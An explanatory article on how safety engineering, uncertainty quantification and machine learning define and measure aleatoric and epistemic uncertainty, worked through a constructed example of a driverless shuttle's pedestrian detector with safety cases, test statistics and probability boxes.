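# Definitions and measures of uncertainty in safety engineering, uncertainty quantification and machine-learning safety

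## Safety cases and the two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers, statisticians and machine-learning researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice) is the part that a given model treats as chance variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it. The division matters for driverless vehicles and other autonomous systems because, before such a system enters service, somebody must argue that it is safe enough, using figures that carry both kinds of uncertainty. These figures come from safety engineering, uncertainty quantification (the study of how errors and gaps in knowledge affect the output of computational models) and machine learning. People in the three fields use the same two terms for different things.

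### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance for British defence projects, repeats the Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to show that the system is safe. BSI (2023), in its vocabulary entry *safety case*, uses "acceptably safe" instead. The word "acceptably" matters for any system that learns from data, because nobody can promise that such a system will never fail.

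For driverless cars, the safety case is also becoming a regulatory document. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In March, a co-chair of the drafting group had told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service (session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Much will then depend on how well a manufacturer can address uncertainty in its safety case.

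A constructed example shows the parts of a safety case; no real vehicle lies behind it. A town plans to run a driverless shuttle. A camera and a neural network detect pedestrians, and a "miss" is an encounter in which the detector fails to report a pedestrian who is there. Testers have recorded 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the detector missed 8 of them. The required limit is 1 miss per 1,000 encounters. The safety case for the detector would have these parts:

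- a claim: in the conditions of the service, the detector misses no more than 1 pedestrian per 1,000 encounters;
- evidence: the recordings, the count of misses, and records of how people collected and labelled the data;
- an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, for instance by way of the sub-claim that the recordings represent the encounters the shuttle will have;
- assumptions that the argument takes as given, such as a clean lens and a camera that works to its specification.

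*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) follows a 2019 ISO standard in defining a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the values of a well-defined property and on the uncertainty about whether the values stay within those limits. The shuttle's claim is incomplete by this definition, because it sets a limit on the miss rate but not on the uncertainty about whether the shuttle meets it.

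### Why a learned detector strains the case

A conventional program consists of instructions that a reviewer can read. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a research programme with Airbus, Renault and other manufacturers, points out that data, rather than instructions, determine how a learned component behaves.

Developers usually use machine learning because they cannot write out the instructions for a task, and for the same reason they cannot specify the task completely. Some requirements are easy to state exactly, such as Burton and Herd's example of locating hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. A person in a wheelchair counts, and so does a child half hidden behind a bin, but a life-size figure on a poster does not. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic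 gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify. Training examples fill this gap implicitly, so the dataset becomes part of the specification, including its omissions and labelling mistakes.

Suppose that engineers had closed the gap. Burton and Herd write the safety requirement on a learned model M as a contract:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for every input i

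A(i) stands for the assumptions about the operating conditions and G(i, M(i)) for the guarantee about the model's output, here that it reports the pedestrian. One miss in permitted conditions breaks this contract, and misses will happen. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three sources of error in the learning process, all of which can occur without anything having broken. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true relation between images and pedestrians, however long it is trained. The training set is only a sample of possible images, so the best model for the sample differs from the best model for all of them. The training algorithm may also fail to find the best available solution.

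Since residual errors remain, Burton and Herd weaken the contract to a condition on probability:

P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, which for the shuttle is 0.999. The probability on the left depends on how often each kind of input occurs in operation. The street is an open environment, so nobody can list in advance everything the shuttle will encounter. Clothing styles and vehicle types change, and roadworks appear overnight. Burton and Herd concede that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for a task like driving, so any measured failure rate only approximates the rate in service. This gap is one source of what they call assurance uncertainty, a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the safety argument is complete and valid.

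*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers blame machine learning for too many problems. Any automated vehicle in an open environment, hand-coded or trained, needs a careful definition of the situations it may meet. The paper treats a narrower set of problems as specific to AI, namely whether the dataset is adequate and how a complex, opaque model performs, including its tendency to change its output sharply when the input changes slightly. The paper is right about the open environment, which would still be there if hand-written rules replaced the neural network. Its argument is weaker for the missing specification, because a reviewer could read hand-written rules for recognising a pedestrian and object to them, even though the rules would be crude.

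### Hazards without a fault: ISO 21448

Older practice in the car industry centres on equipment failure. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published ISO 21448 for cases in which that assumption fails. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise because the function is inadequate, even though every part works as built. ISO explicitly counts the inadequacies of machine-learning algorithms among the causes of such hazards. ISO opened the working-draft stage of a second edition on 3 July 2026, and the scope is so far unchanged.

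*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of sensor faults, assigns a photodetector's loss of sensitivity to ISO 26262 because the hardware has degraded. It assigns light scattering in airborne droplets to ISO 21448 because the sensor is intact but the conditions exceed its capabilities. Some cases, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside, fall between the two standards.

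In ISO's account, such a hazard begins with a functional insufficiency, a latent weakness of one of two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in what the developers wrote down. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle cannot handle uncommon road signs because the specification omits them. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. The weakness stays harmless until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the driving scenario, activates it and contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor classification. Harm follows only if the scenario also exposes somebody to the hazard, such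 as a driver close behind, and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

For the shuttle, a low sun behind a pedestrian could be a triggering condition, and the detector's weakness with backlit figures could be a performance insufficiency. The shuttle's operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate, determines whether it should drive into a low sun at all. These conditions can include place, time of day, weather and the state of the vehicle, such as its speed. The operational design domain gives a safety case its "stated environment", and narrowing the domain is often the simplest way to make a claim easier to support.

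The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the resulting four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The work concentrates on areas 2 and 3. Developers search for triggering conditions, which makes unknown scenarios known, and then change the function or restrict its use until the known scenarios are safe enough. For a learned model, Burton and Herd equate known triggering conditions with inputs that reveal a weakness in the model, and unknown ones with inputs that nobody considered in the training and test sets.

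Area 3 is hard to gather evidence about because nobody can write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO 21448 deals with this problem. Developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then explore real traffic and run long fleet tests, expecting unknown hazards to turn up in proportion to their frequency. In the standard's example of an emergency braking system, the hazard is unintended braking and the benchmark is human driving. Dividing the total distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions, and the system must not brake without cause more than once per that distance on average. From this criterion, developers derive a validation target, such as a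 distance to drive in testing. Betschinske and colleagues warn that the same derivation gives impractical distances for highly automated vehicles. They reviewed the proposed ways to reduce the driving and found none that could fully replace it.

### Chance, ignorance and Knight's distinction

Coin tosses illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a forecaster knows that a coin is fair, the next toss comes up heads with probability 1/2, and a thousand practice tosses would not improve the forecast because all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the coin is bent and the forecaster finds every long-run share of heads between 0 and 1 equally plausible, the probability of heads on the next toss is also 1/2. A thousand practice tosses would improve this forecast a great deal, because they would reduce the epistemic uncertainty about the coin's bias.

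Variance, the usual measure of spread, makes the difference visible. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next toss then splits into two terms:

Var(toss) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the chance variation that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned θ. The second, the epistemic part, is the spread of the forecaster's beliefs about θ. For the fair coin the sum is 1/4 + 0. For the bent coin it is 1/6 + 1/12, which is also 1/4. After 100 tosses of the bent coin with 60 heads, the variance is about 0.238 + 0.002. The total has hardly changed, but the epistemic share has fallen from a third to about one per cent.

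The split depends on the model. A physicist who films the thumb and computes the coin's flight could predict some of the tosses, so for her, some of the apparent chance was ignorance. Both terms also require a single fixed θ that describes the situation, so neither covers the case where the person tossing secretly swaps coins. Many safety engineers use "ontological uncertainty" for the possibility that the model leaves out something relevant, such as this swap, though some authors use the term differently.

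The economist Frank Knight drew an older distinction in 1921, between risk and uncertainty. In Burton and Herd's summary, a person decides under certainty when she knows the consequences of every option, under risk when she knows the possible futures and their probabilities, and under uncertainty when she knows the possible futures but not their probabilities. This distinction does not match the aleatoric/epistemic one. The forecaster with evenly spread beliefs about the bent coin has all the probabilities she needs, so she decides under risk, although a third of her variance is epistemic. A colleague who sees no basis for any distribution over θ would be deciding about the same coin under uncertainty in Knight's sense.

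Burton and Herd describe safety assurance as an effort to reach decisions under risk when certainty is unattainable, and they class their probability condition as such a decision. That classification depends on how well we know the frequency of each input, and they say this knowledge is never complete. For the unknown scenarios of ISO 21448, even the list of possible futures is incomplete, so none of Knight's three types, as Burton and Herd state them, fits.

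### The question in each field

Safety engineers estimate a system's failure rate over a whole class of use, such as misses per 1,000 encounters. They also ask how sure they can be of that rate, given the strength of the evidence and argument behind it.

Specialists in uncertainty quantification assess how far they can trust a computational model's output, given uncertainty about the model's inputs and form. The shuttle's developers might calculate its stopping distance as vt + v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. The input μ is uncertain because friction varies with rain and fallen leaves, and because the developers may have measured it badly. The formula also ignores the slope of the road, which creates uncertainty about the model's form that a better value of μ would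 not remove.

Machine-learning researchers mostly ask how far they can trust a single prediction. For example, the detector might process one camera image and give the presence of a pedestrian a score of 0.93. Burton and Herd caution that such a score may not match the actual probability of being correct. Even a trustworthy score applies to only one image. Judging whether the shuttle meets the town's limit, which covers all its future encounters, also requires evidence about which images the detector will receive on the street.

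## How safety engineers define and measure uncertainty

Safety engineers classify failures by cause before they quantify any of them. This classification resembles the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but differs from it, most clearly for software.

### Random and systematic failures

*Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) divides the malfunctions that ISO 26262 covers into random hardware errors and systematic errors, with software only in the second group. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems and the model for ISO 26262, makes the same division.

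A random hardware failure occurs when a physical part degrades, for instance when a solder joint in the shuttle's camera cracks. Nobody can predict exactly when a particular camera will fail, but a supplier can run thousands of identical cameras, count the failures and estimate the failure rate. Both standards set numerical targets for such rates. A systematic failure results from a mistake in specification, design or manufacture. It recurs in every copy of the product whenever the same conditions occur, until somebody corrects the mistake. Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out.

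For systematic failures, the standards regulate the development process instead of setting a failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises the procedure in ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by people's exposure to it and by how well somebody could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which sets how rigorous and independent the development and checking must be. Developers then have to specify the software's safety requirements, verify each unit and test the integrated program. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) points out the weakness of this approach, which is that engineers know good processes help but usually know very little about how much a process has improved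 any particular system.

It is tempting to read "random" as aleatoric and "systematic" as epistemic. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) even uses "systematic uncertainty" as another name for epistemic uncertainty. But the standards sort the causes of failures, whereas the aleatoric/epistemic division sorts the reasons why somebody cannot predict them. Both reasons apply to both kinds of failure:

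| | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware failure: a camera chip burns out | In which hour this chip will fail | What the failure rate of such chips is on cobbled streets |
| Systematic failure: a bug in the braking software | When traffic will next produce the conditions that set off the bug | Whether the bug exists, and how often those conditions arise |

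A learned detector does not fit the standards' scheme well. Delseny and colleagues call machine learning fundamentally stochastic and classical software essentially deterministic. This contrast is fair for training, which usually involves random starting values and random ordering of the examples, but misleading for the finished detector. Once developers freeze its parameters, the detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so if it misses a backlit child once, it will miss the identical image again. Its misses therefore behave like systematic failures, but the town has set a rate for them, which is how the standards treat random hardware failures.

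*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) lists four things that traditional safety engineering relies on: a human who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes testing possible, a well-defined operating context, and a complete and correct specification before operation begins. The shuttle has no driver to take over, and its specification is incomplete. The town wants to know the rate of misses because it is more informative than checking the developers' work against that specification, which would leave much about the shuttle's safety unsettled.

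### Where the chance in software comes from

If a program always treats the same input in the same way, it may seem odd to give it a probability of failure. Littlewood and Rushby locate the chance in the demands, meaning the occasions on which the world calls on the program to act. For a randomly selected demand, the program either fails or does not, and the failure probability is the proportion of failures in an imaginary, infinitely long sequence of independently selected demands. In symbols:

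failure probability = Σ q(x) · f(x), summed over all possible demands x

The term q(x) is the probability that demand x occurs in operation, and f(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Since f is deterministic, the only randomness is in which demands occur, for example which pedestrian steps off which kerb and in what light.

The failure probability corresponds to the bent coin's bias. Uncertainty about whether the detector will miss the next pedestrian is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the value of the failure probability is epistemic.

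Under this definition, a program's failure probability depends on where it is used. A detector running the same code has one miss rate outside a school and another outside a railway station. The definition also limits what "irreducible" means. In an example from the National Academies, analysts know a sensor's false-alarm rate, but whether it will give a false alarm on a particular day is still random. Further study of the sensor would not reduce this uncertainty, but buying a better sensor would.

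### "Possibly perfect" software

Littlewood and Rushby studied a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that one of them had helped assess in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was faultless, so assessors required a probability of failure on demand no higher than 1 in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

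The probability that both channels fail on the same demand is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance term for shared difficulty. Experiments with independently written programs have shown that the product alone is wrong, because some demands are harder than others and tend to make both programs fail. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, the product is one in a million, but assessors rarely have a way to estimate the covariance that must be added to it.

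Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking a different question about the simple channel, B. They call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail, however long it operates, and they use the probability that B is not perfect, pB, in place of its failure rate. The argument then takes three steps:

- The system fails only if both channels fail, and a perfect B never fails. So a system failure requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
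- The authors assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails.
- Suppose that the assessors know pA, the failure probability of A, and pB. Learning that B has a flaw somewhere then gives them no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, because imperfection belongs to the whole channel and not to any one demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

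The result is a conservative bound:

P(system fails on a random demand) ≤ pA × pB

All of this reasoning is aleatoric and treats pA and pB as known numbers. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about these numbers, and the beliefs may be linked. If they see A fail in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which also lowers their confidence in B. Littlewood and Rushby account for such links with a probability C that the two channels share a mistake, and they assume that the system certainly fails if such a mistake exists. The bound becomes approximately C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessors' own probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect.

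They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, a figure borrowed from British assessors, who commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. With PA = 10⁻³ and, for illustration, PB = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If doubt about B's perfection falls tenfold, to PB = 10⁻³, the bound falls only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because most of it now comes from C, the doubt about the shared requirements.

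Littlewood and Rushby class the imperfection of B as aleatoric, which is debatable because a finished program either contains a flaw or does not. To give the probability a meaning "in the world", they imagine the program as a random draw from all the programs such a team might have written for the problem. They admit that this interpretation is harder to give than the one for A. Someone considering only the installed program would more naturally call the uncertainty epistemic.

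For the shuttle, the detector could only serve as A, since a single failure in testing disproves a claim of perfection and the testers have recorded 8 failures. A simple laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any obstacle might serve as B. But the claim of perfection would have to cover the scanner's whole design, including its behaviour in fog, and that is much harder to argue than the correctness of a short program.

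### Scenarios, frequencies and gaps in the model

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a whole system with probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how initial events and component failures combine into accidents. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave the method its best-known definition of risk. An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario s has a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the complete set of triplets (s, p, x). The paper rejects the formula "probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor accident as equal whenever the two products match.

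They also separate two meanings of "probability". They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which may be imaginary, and "probability" for a measure of somebody's state of knowledge. One number is enough to forecast the next toss of the bent coin, but a forecast of the share of heads in 10,000 tosses should be a curve that spreads probability over the possible frequencies. The forecaster can calculate the single number by averaging over the curve but cannot recover the curve from the number.

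Kaplan and Garrick therefore replace the p in each triplet with such a curve, which they call a "probability of frequency". The frequency represents the aleatoric uncertainty, and the width of the curve shows the epistemic uncertainty. For the shuttle, one triplet might be a missed pedestrian in the vehicle's path, a curve over the possible miss rates, and the expected injury.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps this structure and subdivides the epistemic part. NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), also known as NUREG-1855, went through a revision in 2017. In the revised guidance, the risk model itself represents the aleatoric uncertainty, since it already treats equipment failures and human errors as random events. NRC then distinguishes three types of epistemic uncertainty:

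| Type | What the analysts do not know | Usual treatment | In the shuttle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The value of an input, such as a failure rate | A probability distribution, carried through the calculation | The miss rate, estimated from 10,000 encounters |
| Model | Which of several defensible models is right | Recalculation with other assumptions, or a model that experts generally accept | Whether one constant miss rate will do, or whether it must vary with the light |
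| Completeness | What the model leaves out | A deliberately pessimistic estimate for known gaps, safety margins for unknown ones | Street situations that nobody has considered |

Parameter uncertainty has the most mature methods, but analysts can underestimate the chance of joint failures if they treat the uncertain failure rates of identical parts as independent. Suppose the shuttle carries two identical cameras, and the engineers think the chance of a camera failing on a given day is either 0.001 or 0.003, with equal probability. Squaring the average, 0.002, gives a 4 in a million chance that both fail on the same day. But the cameras are the same make, so whichever value is right applies to both. The correct chance is the average of 0.001² and 0.003², which is 5 in a million. The NRC calls this link the state-of-knowledge correlation and asks analysts to account for it where it matters.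 It is also why Littlewood and Rushby could not simply multiply their assessors' beliefs.

Analysts rarely assign a probability to model uncertainty. They could weight several models by their credibility, but NRC notes that they usually choose one model and check whether another would change the decision. The guidance gives digital control equipment as an example of model uncertainty, because engineers do not fully understand how it fails. NRC also acknowledges that model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty cannot be precisely separated, since changing a parameter can amount to a slight change in the model's form.

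Completeness uncertainty is the hardest type to quantify. Kaplan and Garrick propose an extra category, "other", for scenarios that nobody has thought of, in reply to a critic who distrusted every risk analysis because of them. These scenarios have not yet occurred, and analysts can use this fact as evidence in Bayes' theorem. For the shuttle, if no "other" scenario had occurred in 10,000 encounters, a uniform prior would give a 95% probability that the frequency of such scenarios is below 0.0003.

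This figure deserves little trust because analysts add each unforeseen scenario to the list once it occurs, so the count for "other" is zero by definition, however often surprises happen. The rate at which testing reveals new kinds of situation would be better evidence. The NRC classifies unknown omissions as epistemic uncertainty, whereas Gansch and Adee's later taxonomy puts them in a separate category, ontological uncertainty.

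### What 10,000 encounters show

The shuttle's 8 misses in 10,000 encounters give a point estimate of 0.0008 for the miss rate, which is within the limit of 0.001. Assessors can use either of two calculations to find out how strongly this evidence supports the claim that the true rate is within the limit. Both produce a "confidence", but Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the word means something radically different in each.

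The classical calculation identifies the miss rates that the test results make implausible. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.00144 would miss 8 or fewer pedestrians in only 5% of test campaigns of this size, so 0.00144 is the one-sided 95% upper bound, well above the limit of 0.001. A detector exactly at the limit would miss 8 or fewer in about 33% of campaigns, so the result is quite compatible with a detector that fails to meet the requirement.

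The Bayesian calculation assigns the unknown rate a probability distribution. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes the assessor's beliefs before the test, and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the probability that the true rate is below 0.001 is about 67% after the update. The probability of a miss at the next encounter, averaged over the updated distribution, is about 0.0009.

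By either calculation, the estimate is within the limit, but the evidence does not show at the 95% level that the detector meets it. To pass at that level under the classical calculation, the detector could have missed at most 4 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, or none in about 3,000. If it kept missing 8 in every 10,000, the testers would need about 70,000 encounters in total to show that it meets the limit, because the estimate is so close.

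The Bayesian figure also depends on the prior. A uniform prior implies that the detector was as likely as not to miss more than half of all pedestrians, which no developer believes. A prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of the miss rate raises the figure from 67% to about 78%. Both figures are below 95%, so the conclusion is the same under either prior, but in a closer case it could depend on which prior is used.

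### Where the calculation breaks

Both calculations assume that the test encounters are independent draws from the mix the shuttle will meet in service. Littlewood and Rushby call testing "statistically valid" only if the testers select cases with the same probabilities as real operation and have a sound way of judging each result. Under those conditions, they consider it feasible for testing to support claims of failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁴. The shuttle's limit is ten times as high, so the difficulty is meeting these conditions, not running enough encounters.

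A change in the mix of encounters can overturn the result. Suppose the detector missed 2 of 9,000 encounters in daylight and 6 of 1,000 at dusk. If dusk accounts for 30% of encounters in winter, the expected miss rate rises to about 0.002, twice the limit, although the detector is the same. The upper bound of 0.00144 does not account for this change, because it covers only random variation in sampling from the original mix.

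Labelling the recordings can also introduce error, because people can overlook the same half-hidden pedestrians as the detector. Three misses overlooked this way would bring the count to 11 and the point estimate above the limit. Salako and Muhammad point out that after a monitor has braked the vehicle, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so engineers must reconstruct it from recordings and simulation. Their statistical model leaves out the uncertainty in the resulting labels.

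Encounters can also depend on one another. If all 6 misses at dusk came from one group of walkers on one evening, they carry less information than 6 misses on separate evenings. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) model this dependence by adding a second unknown to the failure probability, the probability that a program fails again immediately after a failure.

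Finally, the detector has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Developers usually retrain a model when they find misses, and under this rule, retraining the shuttle's detector would reset its count of encounters to zero.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) fitted growth models, which extrapolate the trend across versions, to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. It recommends such models for planning tests. The 2020 paper rightly rejects them as a basis for safety claims, because the latest update could have made the car worse even after a long record of improvement.

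### Conservative Bayesian inference

One way to deal with the shortage of test data is to use what engineers knew before the road tests. But to apply Bayes' theorem, an assessor needs a complete prior distribution over failure rates, and hardly anybody has beliefs that detailed. Zhao and colleagues warn that a mathematically convenient distribution adds assumptions nobody can justify, and that these can dominate the answer when failures are rare.

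Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks the assessor for only three numbers:

- ε, the engineering goal, a failure rate stricter than the required limit;
- θ, the assessor's confidence before testing that the system meets this goal;
- a lower limit, the best failure rate that current technology could achieve.

Infinitely many prior distributions agree with these three numbers. The method picks the one that yields the lowest confidence after the test. Zhao and colleagues prove that this worst prior puts all its weight on two rates, a and b, and that the resulting confidence that the true rate meets the limit is:

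θ·L(a) / [ θ·L(a) + (1 − θ)·L(b) ], where L(x) = xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of failures in n trials, and L(x) measures how well a failure rate of x accounts for the results. The rate a is the one between the lower limit and the goal that accounts for the results worst, and b is the one above the required limit that accounts for them best.

The paper applies the method to fatalities and crashes per mile, but the formula also works for encounters. Suppose the shuttle's engineers aim for a miss rate of 0.0005 and testing produces no misses. If the assessor was 90% confident before testing that the shuttle met this goal, about 1,500 encounters are enough for 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 0.001, compared with about 3,000 in the classical calculation. If the assessor was only 50% confident, the figure rises to about 5,900, so with a weak prior the conservative method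 requires more testing than the classical one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly concludes that the method can reduce road-test mileage to a feasible level if confidence is already relatively high.

With the actual 8 misses, the method does not help the case for the shuttle. With the same goal, 90% prior confidence and a lower limit of 0.0004, the conservative confidence that the detector meets the town's limit is about 70%. This is lower than before the test, because 8 misses fit a rate just above 0.001 better than a rate of 0.0004. With a lower limit of 0.0001, the confidence falls to less than 0.1%. The worst prior in that case allows only two possibilities, an excellent detector and one that just fails the requirement, and 8 misses make the excellent one very unlikely. No engineer would hold such a belief, but it is consistent with the three numbers. An assessor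 who wants a more reasonable answer has to supply and defend more prior knowledge.

The method also makes most of the same assumptions as the simpler calculations. In its basic form, it assumes that the vehicle is finished, that conditions don't change, and that each mile is an independent trial with a constant failure probability. Zhao and colleagues add a version for a changed vehicle or a new environment, but it requires beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related.

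Salako and Muhammad examine another weak point, missing detail in the records. Some logs record that a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They find that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also say that assuming successive classifications are independent is an approximation at best.

The prior confidence also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues would draw it mainly from the simple safety subsystems around the learned components, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They would also use simulation and the record of similar systems. Such evidence is thinner for a neural detector on its own, and a figure like 90% would need a separate supporting argument. Zhao and colleagues also accept that some targets will remain out of practical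 reach. They give the example of a likely target for autonomous cars, a fatality rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, which is seven orders of magnitude below the shuttle's limit per encounter.

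## How uncertainty quantification separates variability from ignorance

Although testers can record thousands of encounters for the shuttle's detector, they cannot stage that many emergency stops on every street in every kind of weather. The developers therefore rely on a computational model to find out whether the shuttle can stop in time. Specialists in uncertainty quantification design their methods around such models, and many of these methods keep variability and ignorance separate throughout the calculation instead of merging them into one probability.

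### Inputs, form and numerical error

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) sort the sources of uncertainty by where they enter the calculation. These sources include the model's inputs, such as road friction, its form, such as the assumption of a level road, and numerical error. Numerical error arises because computers solve most engineering equations only approximately. They divide space and time into finite steps, stop iterating before the answer has fully settled, and round numbers. Programming mistakes also count as numerical error and are the hardest part to estimate, since programmers usually remove the ones they know about.

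Any of these uncertainties can be aleatoric, epistemic or a mixture. Roy and Oberkampf represent variation (aleatoric uncertainty) with a probability distribution. They represent ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) with an interval, meaning that the true value lies between two limits and no value in between is more likely than any other. They represent a mixture with a distribution whose parameters are intervals. For example, an engineer with measurements of only three parts from a new production line may believe that the lengths follow a normal distribution but know its mean and standard deviation only roughly.

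### The two loops

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 13 m ahead of the point where the shuttle's brakes begin to act. The stopping distance from that point includes no delay, so it is v²/(2μg), and the shuttle reaches the crossing if this exceeds 13 m. In the logs, the speed v varies from one approach to the next and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. The friction coefficient μ is fixed on this stretch of road today, but the developers know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7.

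Roy and Oberkampf recommend nested sampling for such a problem:

1. In the outer loop, choose a friction value from the interval. The choice carries no probability. It is merely a value that could be true.
2. In the inner loop, hold that friction fixed, draw many speeds from the normal distribution and calculate the stopping distance for each. The results form a cumulative curve, which gives the share of stops that end within any given distance.
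3. Repeat both steps for other friction values, including the two ends of the interval.
4. Draw the outermost limits of all the curves. The region between them is a probability box, or p-box.

At a friction of 0.4, the shuttle overruns whenever its speed exceeds 10.1 m/s, which happens in about 42% of approaches. At 0.7, its speed would have to exceed 13.4 m/s, more than six standard deviations above the mean, so the shuttle practically never overruns. The chance of overrunning is therefore anywhere from almost 0 to about 42%.

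The box shows that between 58% and almost 100% of stops end in time at a distance of 13 m, and that the distance that covers 95% of stops is between 8.5 m and 14.9 m. The curves slope because the speed varies, and the width of the box comes from the unknown friction.

If the town requires 95% of stops to end within the gap, the lower of the two shares must be at least 95%. Roy and Oberkampf apply the same rule to a beam that must bend less than 5 mm with a probability of 0.95. The shuttle fails because the developers can assure only 58%. It would meet the requirement at any friction above 0.46, so measuring the road's friction could help. If the developers found that friction is never below 0.5, the worst-case chance of overrunning would fall to about 0.5%.

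The curves in the box are easy to misread as confidence limits. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that separating the two kinds of uncertainty in a nested simulation can mislead people about the confidence in the estimated probabilities. When the outer loop uses an interval, a curve halfway across the box is no more significant than any other, and there is no basis for saying that the true curve has an even chance of lying to its left.

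The order of the loops can also change the answer. Roy and Balch (2012) explain in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust* that an outer loop over the unknown quantity is correct if that quantity is constant or independent of the varying inputs. If the analyst does not know whether they are linked, the loops should be swapped, so that the analyst first draws a speed and then finds the whole range of stopping distances that the possible friction values allow. Speed and friction would be linked if, for example, the shuttle slowed down on wet roads. In the braking example, both orders give the same limits, because lower friction always lengthens the stop.

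The two loop orders give different results in one of Roy and Balch's test problems, where the output is (X + Y − 1)², X varies uniformly between 0 and 1, and Y is known only to lie between 0 and 1. With Y in the outer loop, Y stays fixed while X varies, and the chance that the output is at most 0.16 lies between 40% and 80%. With Y in the inner loop, Y can change with X, and the chance lies anywhere between 0 and 100%. Not knowing whether two inputs are linked can therefore widen the range of probabilities as much as not knowing the value of one of them.

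### Adding the faults of the model

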